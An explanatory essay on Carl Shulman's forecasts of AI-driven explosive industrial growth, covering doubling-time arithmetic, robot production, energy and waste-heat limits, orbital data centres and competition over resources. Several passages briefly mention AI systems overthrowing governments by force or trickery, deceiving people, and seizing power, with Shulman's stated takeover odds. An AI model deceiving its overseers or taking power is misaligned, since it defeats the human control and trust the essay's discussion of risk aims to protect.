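# Carl Shulman on industrial growth, energy and legal order after AGI

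## What does Shulman predict, and what does he assume?

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who works on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence and on threats to human survival. He studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard, then law at New York University. In 2023 he was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and global health, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He keeps a low profile and has shared much of his thinking publicly only in conversation. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Robert Wiblin says Shulman has influenced the discussion of existential risk as much as anyone.

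Shulman's forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn to do every job people can do, including research, management and the control of robots. Once AGI exists, he argues, machines can build more machines without needing more human workers. The world economy now doubles in about 15 years, and Shulman thinks it could eventually double in well under a year. He fears that such rapid change would let a few people, one state or the AIs themselves seize power.

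Shulman sets out his case in four long interviews. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 14 June 2023) explains how AI could speed up AI research and then industry. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 26 June 2023) covers how AI systems might overthrow governments and how people might detect deception by AI. The third interview (Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 27 June 2024) returns to the economics, responds to economists' objections and ends with the moral status of AI systems. The fourth (80,000 Hours, July 2024) discusses government, including AI advisers, coups, treaties and whether companies should pause their research. The 2024 interviews appear to be his latest long statement of the case, and there is no known public revision of it.

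### From software to a contest over power

Each step of Shulman's argument depends on the one before, and the first takes place inside the AI companies. People now invent the training methods, design the chips and run the chip factories. If AI takes over a growing share of that work, each improvement in AI would speed up the next. Shulman and others call this period an intelligence explosion.

Shulman expects AI to improve software faster than hardware at first. As he explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a better algorithm can run at once on every GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) already in a data centre, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, the first of which take months to arrive. He expects this to continue until software nears the limits of the existing hardware. By then, he predicts, the same AI systems will be able to design new chips and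 chip factories. They will also be able to control robots, which he thinks is the main thing robotics lacks. AI will direct human workers at first and robots later, as factories make more robots and more factories. This self-replicating industrial system will grow until it runs short of energy, materials or capacity to shed heat. After that, wealth and military strength will depend on who controls the machines and who holds natural resources, most of which lie outside any state's territory.

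Shulman told 80,000 Hours that his argument mostly holds even if models only reach the upper bounds of human ability, because they can be copied.

Shulman expects the explosion to begin before AGI, when help from AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent. AI systems with obvious gaps in their abilities could do this by taking on work in bulk that no employer would pay people to do, such as writing a billion programming problems for the next model to practise on. An AI that at least matched humans at everything would arrive well into the process. Factories already make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year, and if each did the work of 40 researchers or more, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

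### Why soon, and how sure he is

The timing depends on how fast the inputs to AI are growing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman cited estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these inputs, that spending on big training runs was doubling about every six months, hardware efficiency every two years, and algorithmic efficiency in less than a year. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the figure he used elsewhere in the interview, these rates add up to four doublings a year, or a sixteenfold annual rise in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

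Half of those doublings came from higher spending, which can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. Ten more doublings in spending would raise the cost of a training run from $100 million to $100 billion in five years, and a few more after that would take up a noticeable share of the world economy. Shulman therefore assigned an unusually large share of his probability for AGI to the ten years after 2023. If the build-up ended without AGI, further progress would be limited by ordinary growth in population and output.

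Shulman's case that this build-up could reach AGI is partly biological. Evolution produced intelligence by blind search, which he treats as an upper bound on how hard the task can be. He also cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose neuron counts make the human brain look like a scaled-up primate brain. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood, which is roughly analogous to an AI model having more parameters and more training. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much more computing AGI would need. Shulman therefore spreads his belief fairly evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude and observes that the build-up would cross roughly half of them.

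Shulman's stated odds are less precise than his arithmetic might suggest. When Wiblin asked him in 2024 how likely the transition was to happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years, Shulman told 80,000 Hours it was "more likely than not" but didn't give a number. He called it "quite likely" that self-reproducing industry would at some point grow to its natural limits.

In the second Dwarkesh Podcast interview, in 2023, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. This figure covers AIs overthrowing governments by force or trickery, but not a society choosing to share power with them. In the 2000s he might have said 10 per cent, partly because he then hoped for 40 or 50 years to prepare. In 2024 he still saw a serious risk, but said takeover was "not my median outcome".

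He also told Patel that his views were "contrarian and not widely held". He said that AI researchers who answered surveys expected AGI later than he did and gave lower odds of catastrophe, and that only a modest majority of them accepted the general argument for an intelligence explosion. Share prices are a bigger problem for his view, because if investors believed his predictions, AI companies would already make up a large part of the world's invested wealth. Shulman conceded that his position conflicts with the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known, and said the market was still catching up. The chip and software firms that he and others had picked out in the 2010s did beat the market, but they would also have done so if AI were only going to be a very profitable industry.

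### The input-output ratio

Shulman accepts the common objection that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and asks how much harder. His figures for chips come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Over the period he cites, the computing a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, while the research workforce behind it rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Computing per dollar therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of the workforce. Patel quoted annual growth rates from the same study, 35 per cent for transistor density and 7 per cent for researchers, which give a ratio of about 4.4.

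While people do the research, such figures mean the industry must keep hiring faster than the population grows to maintain its rate of progress. If AI supplies the labour instead, twice the computing power can run twice as many AI workers.

In the chip figures, each doubling of performance raised the labour needed for the next by about 16 per cent (the twentieth root of 18 is 1.16). Twice the workers would finish 1.16 times the work in 58 per cent of the time. If one doubling took 24 months, the next would take 14, then 8, then less than 5. In any field, a ratio above one means that each doubling comes sooner than the last. At exactly one, the growing difficulty absorbs all the new labour and the pace stays constant. Below one, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

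On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman used less optimistic estimates for software. He suggested that each doubling of efficiency might make the next one 25 to 35 per cent harder, which implies a ratio between 2.3 and 3.1. If the first doubling takes eight months, the difficulty rises by 30 per cent each time, and AI does all the research, the next three doublings take 5.2, 3.4 and 2.2 months. Continued forever, the series would fit infinitely many doublings into less than two years, so the formula has to fail at some point. Shulman expects it to fail when software approaches the best that the available chips can run, though nobody knows where that limit is.

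### Where the loop could break

The calculation assumes that research is limited by labour. Shulman says that if the work needs other inputs, those eventually become the bottleneck.

The obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Software improved quickly in years when laboratories were also doubling their spending on hardware about every six months, and Shulman acknowledged that some of the apparent software progress came from the extra chips, which allowed more experiments. The historical ratio may therefore overstate the researchers' contribution. If a vast staff of AI researchers shared a fixed stock of GPUs, each doubling of their number could produce a good deal less progress. How much less is probably the largest unknown in the first link of the chain, and it is hard to estimate from past data because labour and computing power rose together. When Patel brought up the expense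 of testing ideas on very large models, Shulman answered that AIs could learn from small networks and small problems, but this helps only to the extent that small-scale results carry over to large models.

Patel also objected that a few exceptional people may produce most of the breakthroughs, so a laboratory that automates everything else would still move at their pace. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this. He compared it to a self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate, which saves the driver's wage but loses the savings to insurance. The stronger such bottlenecks are, he said, the more of the gains will come only with full AGI. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the forecast hard to test early, because sceptics and believers in strong bottlenecks would both predict several years of little gain.

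In 2023 there was little direct evidence that the loop had started. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was hearing from researchers at leading laboratories that AI helped them little in the work they knew best, and more when they had to write code outside their own field. Patel suggested that unreliable AI might never contribute enough to become reliable. Shulman replied that this unreliability was why the loop was not yet running, and based his argument on the growth of the inputs. He would look for AI contributing as much as the human staff, which might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from eight months to four.

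By 2024 Shulman was unsure whether software alone could drive the explosion. He told 80,000 Hours that it might also take better chips and more factories to make them, but he felt relatively confident that there would be a period of rapid growth by one route or another.

The later steps in Shulman's argument may not depend on an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), called an intelligence explosion implausible and put their timelines at 2045 or later. Besiroglu had studied the returns to software effort, and Shulman had cited his research. Yet both still expected AI to make the economy double every year or two, driven by more hardware and many complementary innovations.

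## How could automated industry double in months?

Shulman argues that once AI can do the thinking, industry will be short of physical labour. In 2023 the world made only a few hundred thousand industrial robots, so at first people would do the physical work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described an untrained worker wearing a smartphone on a headset while an AI watches through the camera and explains each movement. He guessed that physical motion makes up about 10 per cent of present work, since even factory staff spend much of their time looking and deciding. If AI took over the rest, office workers could move to manual jobs, and a rich country would have about ten times as much physical labour available.

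These workers would then convert existing factories. American manufacturers made a similar switch to weapons in the Second World War, over several years and without AI managers. Shulman's example was the car industry, which makes over 60 million cars and earns more than $2 trillion a year. If car plants made the same mass of robots instead of cars, he said, they could produce a billion human-sized robots a year. Within a year, robots working around the clock would be doing more physical work than people. The robots would then build the next factories, and their number would double every few months.

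The arithmetic on mass is correct. Sixty million cars at 1,500 kg each weigh as much as a billion robots at 90 kg each. The claim about labour is also roughly right. A robot that runs all week works about as many hours as four full-time employees, so some 850 million robots could match the world's 3.6 billion workers.

But mass is the measure most favourable to his case. Divided among a billion robots, the car industry's revenue would come to only about $2,000 each, while the better industrial robots of 2023 cost about $50,000. Floor space also gives a lower figure. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 vehicles for a car plant. At that density, the world's car factories would make about 54 million humanoids a year, and a billion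 would need 18 times the space.

Current output is far below either figure. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms. Going from 16,000 humanoids to a billion would take 16 doublings, or eight years at the recent pace of one every six months. They doubt this pace means much, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

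Denain and Rivière also found it plausible that, if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate excludes the two things Shulman is counting on for speed, AI management and robots that build robots. It still suggests that the first phase would take years if AI management made little difference.

Their wartime figures give Shulman's claim more support. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the war and tank production about 4.5-fold, so they doubled roughly every eight and six months, respectively. But those factories could take workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy, while Shulman's claim requires the whole industrial system to double, including the steelworks and the toolmakers.

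### Payback in money and in machines

How fast automated industry could double depends on how long a machine must work to pay for its replacement. Shulman's simplest example is the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, which cost about $30,000. He thinks it computes about as fast as a human brain, though with less memory. He told 80,000 Hours that a chip doing work worth $100 an hour earns back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous use.

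He accepted that chips would cost more if the industry tried to expand very quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. If it had to recover the full value of those assets from one year's sales, its prices would rise at most 2.4-fold. Even if the price of a finished chip rose as much, the chip would earn it back in only a month.

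The $100 wage is harder to defend. Skilled work pays that much because skilled people are scarce, and hundreds of millions of AI workers would push the wage down. Even at $3.42 an hour, a $30,000 chip would earn back its price within a year, before electricity costs. But a high wage is only evidence that labour is scarce, and doesn't measure how quickly a set of chips, robots and factories could produce another set. When Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Shulman was describing a financial return, Shulman agreed that financial and physical returns would diverge and said the physical return was the important one.

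Shulman tries to make that conversion with an estimate for robots. A $50,000 robot that did a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year would pay for itself in months. Without wages, the remaining costs of building one are materials, the time of the robots that build it, and a share of the factory.

The factory's share of each robot's cost depends on how fast industry has to grow. A factory that lasts ten years normally adds a tenth of its cost to each year's products. If industry must double in one year, that year's output has to cover the factory's whole cost, because later output would come too late. This raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold.

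Shulman argued that other costs would fall by a similar amount. AI would replace expensive human expertise, factories would produce on a much larger scale, and engineers with superhuman skill would improve the designs. He suggested that a robot might then need only $5,000 of inputs at today's prices. The two factors of ten would roughly cancel, leaving a doubling time of less than a year. His case for a doubling time of months depends heavily on the tenfold fall in costs, which he estimated from past industrial progress without working it out in detail. If costs fell only threefold, payback could take about three times as long.

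Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, found a way to estimate the physical return without guessing at future savings. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each one holds. In the standard model of this kind, an economy growing steadily at rate g satisfies

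x = Ax + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the inputs each uses up per unit of output, and B gives the equipment each needs per unit of output. Output has to replace what production consumes and also supply the extra equipment for growth. Binder replaced workers with robots and chips, then looked for the fastest growth the system could sustain.

Binder found a doubling time of about a year with 2017 production methods. Construction delays lengthened it, but it stayed well under two years. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips barely changed the result, because they make up a small part of total output. Binder isn't really an outside sceptic, since he works at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which Shulman advised. But his calculation doesn't depend on high wages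 or cheaper technology. It supports doubling in a year or two fairly well, while Shulman's figure of a few months also requires the technological gains.

Binder also expects a slower start than Shulman, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In his simulations, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

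### Solar power and construction delays

Power sources also have an energy payback time, which is how long they must run to return the energy used to make them. Shulman cited studies that put this at about two-thirds of a year for thin-film solar panels in equatorial deserts. As with robots, fast growth lengthens the payback time because the energy needed to build the panel factory also has to come out of the first year's output.

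Shulman expected roughly another tenfold improvement, and a doubling time for energy of about a month. His evidence was the fall in the price of solar panels from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. Price is an imperfect guide, because a panel can get cheaper without needing less energy to make. Ordinary panels convert a little over 20 per cent of sunlight, and he put the extreme theoretical limit at about 77 per cent, so better conversion could supply less than a fourfold improvement. The rest would have to come from using less energy to make each panel. Binder found that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs would double in closer to two years than one.

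A simple model shows how much construction delays matter. Suppose that machines produce their own value in output every T months, that all this output becomes new machines, and that each new machine starts work L months after the investment. If nothing wears out, the growth rate r solves

rT = e^(−rL)

and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by r. The table uses Shulman's eight months for solar payback, then the same figure after a tenfold gain.

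| Payback time | No delay | 6-month delay | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5.5 months | 8.9 months | 13.7 months |
| 0.8 months | 0.6 months | 2.7 months | 5.5 months |

With a six-month delay, cutting the payback time to a tenth makes growth only about three times as fast. Shulman's "doubling in months" is still possible with ordinary construction delays if payback becomes very short. But doubling every month, his faster figure, would require new factories to be in use within about 26 days if the payback time were 0.8 months.

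### What living things show

Shulman cites biology as evidence that such speeds are physically possible. In ideal conditions, some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double in as little as 12 hours. Duckweed takes a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, and each fly has a small brain and a body that moves.

Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, so a machine economy might need years. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to food and learning. Wild animals spend most of their energy finding food, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed grow to an enormous size in six weeks. People also need years of education, while a trained AI can be copied onto a new chip immediately.

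The examples show that no law of physics stops a complicated, solar-powered system from copying itself within days, but not that a system of mines, steelworks and chip factories could do it. A cyanobacterium builds itself from molecules in the surrounding water, and Shulman noted that somebody has to set up the ideal conditions. He also pointed out that brains grow with random connections, so nobody could load an existing AI onto one the way they can onto a chip.

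In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for even faster growth, with doubling times of a week. They describe a progression from human labour directed by AI to self-replicating machines, and then to manufacturing with atomic precision. Shulman preferred not to rely on atomically precise manufacturing, because its feasibility is controversial and he thinks ordinary robots lead to much the same conclusions.

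### Why growth models accelerate

Standard growth models treat labour as fixed in the short run and capital as something people can accumulate. In a common version, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent. Each further machine adds less output, and eventually saving for more is not worthwhile. This is one reason Americans consume, by Binder's figures, about four-fifths of what they produce.

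If factories can make workers too, capital and labor double together, and output doubles with them. The return on investment no longer falls as the stock of machines grows, so owners have reason to keep reinvesting. This gives steady exponential growth even without new inventions. If the AI workers also do research, each doubling can come sooner than the last, until the economy runs short of natural resources.

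Shulman finds it odd that economists reject a conclusion their own models tend to support. He told 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of them think explosive growth, meaning output growth of at least 30 per cent a year, is very unlikely. In his experience, some were assuming that AI would still be unable to do management, marketing or manual work, and several changed their minds once they considered AI that could do everything. For the remaining objections, he recommended *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Erdil and Besiroglu. He said they tested many of the usual arguments numerically and had trouble finding plausible values that ruled out explosive growth.

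### Slow sectors and human service

Shulman first considers the objection from the Baumol effect. Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending, which slows overall growth. Farming once made up most of the economy, but after it became productive, further gains in farming mattered much less. AI might likewise make manufacturing so productive that growth depends on whatever AI can't improve.

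How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people accept more of one thing in place of another. At an elasticity of one half, a sector whose relative price rises by 10 per cent sells about 5 per cent less relative to the rest. If a sector starts with a share s of spending and never grows, while everything else becomes limitless, total output at that elasticity can rise by a factor of 1/s. A stagnant sector with 1 per cent of spending would therefore allow a hundredfold increase, and one with 20 per cent would allow a fivefold increase, still enough for about six years of explosive growth. At an elasticity of 0.2, however, the 1 per cent sector would limit the increase to about threefold.

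Shulman thinks values that low are implausible. His extreme example is a society that cares only about time with the original Mona Lisa and would not trade an hour of it for a planet-sized palace. He adds that the Industrial Revolution had Baumol effects too and still made people far richer. The economist Chad Jones treated the matter as more open. The summary of his talk in the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* includes the question of whether "the bottlenecks sharply limit this possibility" of faster growth over the next two decades.

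A related objection is that people will want other people to serve them. Shulman responds with the example of a mature robot nanny, which would be available day and night, know the child well, and be able to act as a doctor in an emergency. Human nannies would also be hard to find because everybody would be rich, and few parents would look after a stranger's child all day to pay somebody else to look after theirs. He also argues that companies that kept slow human executives would lose to those that let AI decide, and that where the law required a human signature, somebody would sign what the AI had prepared.

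Some people would surely still pay for human company, but Binder suggests this may not matter much for Shulman's argument, because babysitting and singing could become very expensive while factories, robots and power plants kept doubling. GDP might then grow much more slowly than physical output, but physical output determines how many weapons or solar panels a country can build. The occasional industrial task that machines can't do may not matter much either. If people had to do one task in 20, Binder notes, workers released from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

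### Processes that can't be hurried

Shulman takes calendar time more seriously as a possible limit. Pregnancy takes nine months however many people help, and human populations can't grow much faster than 4 per cent a year. If an essential step in building a factory, such as growing a crystal or cooling metal, took a fixed time, extra workers wouldn't speed it up. He asked for examples of such steps and said he had not found a good one. Chemists can run many experiments in parallel, and simulation can replace some of them, as with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Even so, an essential step that unavoidably took a few months would be enough to rule out monthly doubling.

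Chip factories are the best current example of a slow step. Shulman blamed the delay partly on a shortage of trained staff and partly on caution, because a company that builds too much can lose a fortune if demand falls. AI would supply the expertise, and returns would be so high that nobody would worry about demand.

By late 2026, demand was no longer much of a worry. 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October investor call, reported that the company had about 25 projects under construction and was expanding at an unprecedented pace. TSMC also announced another advanced factory in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. That is still a long wait, some 15 to 20 months, for a company with eager customers and capital spending of $60 billion or more a year. AI engineers might shorten it, but it is unclear by how much.

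### Regulation

Wiblin also doubted that governments would permit so much building. The world struggles to complete a dozen nuclear plants a year, he said, and Shulman's forecast could require thousands every few months. Shulman replied that one willing government might be enough. If the United States banned the new industry, the United Arab Emirates could allow it and raise its income a hundredfold. Other countries would see the results and feel pressure to follow, especially if they feared falling behind militarily.

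He thinks nuclear power is a poor comparison because the rewards for permitting it were small. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the whole world, and no country became defenceless because it lacked civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons offered a much larger advantage, and every great power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. A robot economy would combine that military value with far greater profits, and it could export its machines. Binder, in an interview with Forethought, also argued that output could double about once a year even under heavy regulation.

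The Emirates example is weakest at the start, because a country can't begin the process without advanced chips and the equipment to make more. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States and some of its partners already restrict chip exports. A few governments acting together could therefore hold back a small state for some time, whatever its own laws allowed. Shulman thinks that agreement among the great powers could slow growth significantly.

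### The record so far

One of Shulman's smaller forecasts has almost certainly proved right. In 2023 TSMC said that AI chips brought in 6 per cent of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this was too low. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that high-performance computing made up 68 per cent of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That category includes non-AI processors, but for AI's share to be below 20 per cent, they would have to have brought in over $22 billion that quarter, more than TSMC's total revenue in an average quarter of 2022.

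Shulman was right about demand for chips, but that does not show that the economy will take off. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which add to production in places such as Taiwan. Including the boom in share prices raised the estimated effect to 0.6 per cent. These figures leave out any gains in productivity, and Furman called the signs of those "debatable and not large". A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also found that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far.

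Shulman predicts rapid growth only once people no longer do most of the work. In 2024 he pointed out that if 10 million H100s were made a year and each matched a human brain, they would add little more than 0.1 per cent to the work of the world's 8 billion brains. He also said that each doubling of computing power had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do so few of the economy's tasks. As AI learns to replace people more fully, he expects each doubling of computing power to at least double revenue.

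## Where would growth stop, and what would that do to the balance of power?

Shulman starts with sunlight to estimate how far automated industry could grow before it met natural limits. He told 80,000 Hours that about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while humans use on the order of 10^13 watts. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives world energy consumption in 2022 as 180,000 terawatt-hours, which works out to about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 2,600 watts per person.

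If industry harvested 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight, each of 8 billion people would have between 1.25 and 2.5 million watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100, so a million watts could power 50,000 AIs as efficient as a brain, or 10,000 robots as efficient as a body. Powering both would take two million watts, which is within Shulman's range.

Shulman also estimates the value of the mental work. An AI that worked every hour of the year at $100 an hour would earn $876,000, which he rounds up to nearly a million. With 50,000 AIs for every person on Earth, that comes to $50 billion of labour per person each year, or $43.8 billion without the rounding. Nobody would be that rich in today's terms, because he also expects professional work to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast.

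No computer is yet as energy-efficient as a brain. An H100, which Shulman treats as roughly equivalent to a brain, draws up to 700 watts, so a million watts would run only about 1,400 H100s.

Going from 10^13 to 10^16 watts is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. That would take ten months if energy doubled every month, ten years if it doubled every year, and 150 years at the world economy's present pace of one doubling every 15 years.

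Wiblin found it strange that evolution had left so much energy unused. Plants capture only about 10^14 watts, a few times what civilisation uses. Shulman explained that most sunlight falls on oceans, where life is sparse because nutrients sink, and plants can't cooperate to build a pump to bring the nutrients back up. Photosynthesis also converts a much smaller share of light than solar panels do.

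About half the sunlight reaches the surface, an average of roughly 185 watts per square metre. To supply each person with a million watts, panels with today's efficiency of about 20 per cent would have to cover about 43 per cent of the planet, and land makes up only 29 per cent. At 50 per cent efficiency they would still cover about 17 per cent. Shulman's budget therefore depends on covering much of the sea or using another source of power.

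### Waste heat

Nuclear plants would need far less space, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A million watts for each of 8 billion people comes to about 16 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with about 0.04 today. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material* (Smith, Nicholls and colleagues, 2021) puts the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 watts per square metre. Shulman's budget would have about four times that effect.

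Balbi and Lingam provide a simple equation for the resulting temperature rise, ΔT:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the original surface temperature (about 288 kelvin), Q is the added heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3), and S is the sunlight arriving from space (about 1,361 watts per square metre). If Q is 16, the Earth warms by 4.7°C. This is probably far too low, because the equation leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. For doubled carbon dioxide, it gives only 1.2°C of warming, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 3°C. If waste heat set off the same feedbacks, the eventual warming would be about 12°C.

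Shulman is right that heat would limit growth on Earth, and nuclear power would reach that limit well before it supplied a million watts per person. If people accepted one watt per square metre of extra heat, a quarter of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, energy use could rise only 25-fold, or fewer than five doublings. Each person would then have about 64,000 watts, enough for 3,200 brain-equivalents. Today's reactors also turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so generating a million watts of electricity would release about three million watts of heat.

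Power beamed down from satellites would also add to the Earth's heat, since most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the planet. Panels on the ground add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover, which was already absorbing sunlight. On a surface that reflected 30 per cent of sunlight, a panel that reflected 10 per cent and converted 20 per cent into electricity would add about as much heat as it supplied power. It would add more on bright desert sand and almost none on the sea, which reflects only about 6 per cent. Shulman likes equatorial deserts because panels there quickly generate the energy it took to make them, but deserts are among the worse places for staying within the heat limit, and the open ocean is among the best.

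### Computing in orbit

Shulman thinks a rich society might prefer to leave the oceans alone and move some industry into space. Computing is the obvious candidate, since a data centre in orbit can send a drug design to Earth while its waste heat stays in space. He estimates that the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat, which would leave room for another 31 doublings.

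Companies have started to plan for this, though on a tiny scale by comparison. Scientific American reported that Starcloud, a start-up, had launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one H100, and that Google planned a demonstration for 2027. Nvidia and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also aim to launch a 72-GPU system in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million orbital data centres, but deferred part of the application. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*.

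The economics of data centres in orbit depend mostly on the cost of launch. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) compared the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing in orbit and on the ground. At today's launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram, orbit is much too expensive. At $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt in orbit would cost $48.2 billion, against $37.6 billion for a data centre connected to the grid, and at $100 per kilogram it would cost $35 billion. The saving comes from solar panels, which produce three to five times as much energy in orbit as they would at a good site on Earth. Cooling is manageable, at an estimated 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost. Broken chips are a bigger problem because nobody can replace them in orbit, and the estimate assumes that about 9 per cent of the computing power fails each year.

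Forethought expects orbital data centres to host only a small share of computing until at least 2030, but thinks they could host much of the new computing later in the decade. The forecast assumes no AI capable of transforming the economy, so the move to orbit could be faster in Shulman's scenario. SpaceX has warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Satellite Today (2026).

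These projects already raise the question of who controls access to space. SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket on course to become cheap enough for them soon, and its competitors are several years behind. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned that rival technology companies might have to rely on SpaceX for power beyond the Earth.

### When resources matter more than people

Today a country's economic and military strength depends largely on how many people it has and how skilled they are. Singapore is rich despite having about 8,000 people per square kilometre, compared with two or three in Canada and Australia. Shulman argues that natural resources such as sunlight and minerals will matter more once any country can manufacture workers. A country with more of these resources could support more machines and a larger army, even if it had few citizens.

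Most of these resources are worth little at present because nobody can use them cheaply. Shulman fears that the first state with self-replicating machines will take them while its rivals are still catching up. If its industry doubled 12 times in a year, it would grow 4,096-fold. By then its robots might be on the Moon and the asteroids, and a follower with a much smaller industry would have little hope of removing them. The follower could later acquire the same technology and still be permanently weaker.

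The value of a year's lead depends on the doubling time. The table assumes that both states start with industries of equal size and grow at the same rate, but that one starts a year earlier, and that growth continues until together they have used everything available.

| Doubling time | Leader's industry compared with follower's | Leader's final share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |
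| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 20 months | 1.5 times | 60% |

Shulman's example uses his fastest doubling time. At Binder's estimate of 20 months, a follower could cancel a one-year lead by starting with about 50% more factories. China already manufactures more than the United States, so an American lead in AI might not become an industrial lead. Distance would also slow any rush for the asteroids. NASA's Dawn probe took nearly four years to reach Vesta. Better rockets could shorten the trip, but a one-year lead might still be over before the first machines arrived.

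But a lead in technology could become a lasting lead in resources even if growth were slower. With a doubling time of one year, a state two years ahead would end up with 80 per cent of the resources. That holds only if followers start late and never grow faster than the leader, which is a strong assumption when they can copy what already works.

### Who owns the sea and space?

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that sovereign states claim only a minority of the Earth's surface, because the oceans are largely international waters. This is true of territory in the strict sense, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also gives coastal states an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from shore. There they control fishing, minerals, energy production and the building of installations, so a foreign state couldn't fill the zone with floating solar panels without permission. These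 zones and coastal waters cover about 36 per cent of the ocean. Together with all land outside Antarctica, they bring the area where states control the resources to about 52 per cent of the planet, which still leaves a huge area to compete for.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids any state to claim sovereignty over the high seas but lets all states build installations there, within limits. It treats minerals on the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" and puts an international authority in charge of mining them. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for seabed mining beyond national waters, without waiting for that authority.

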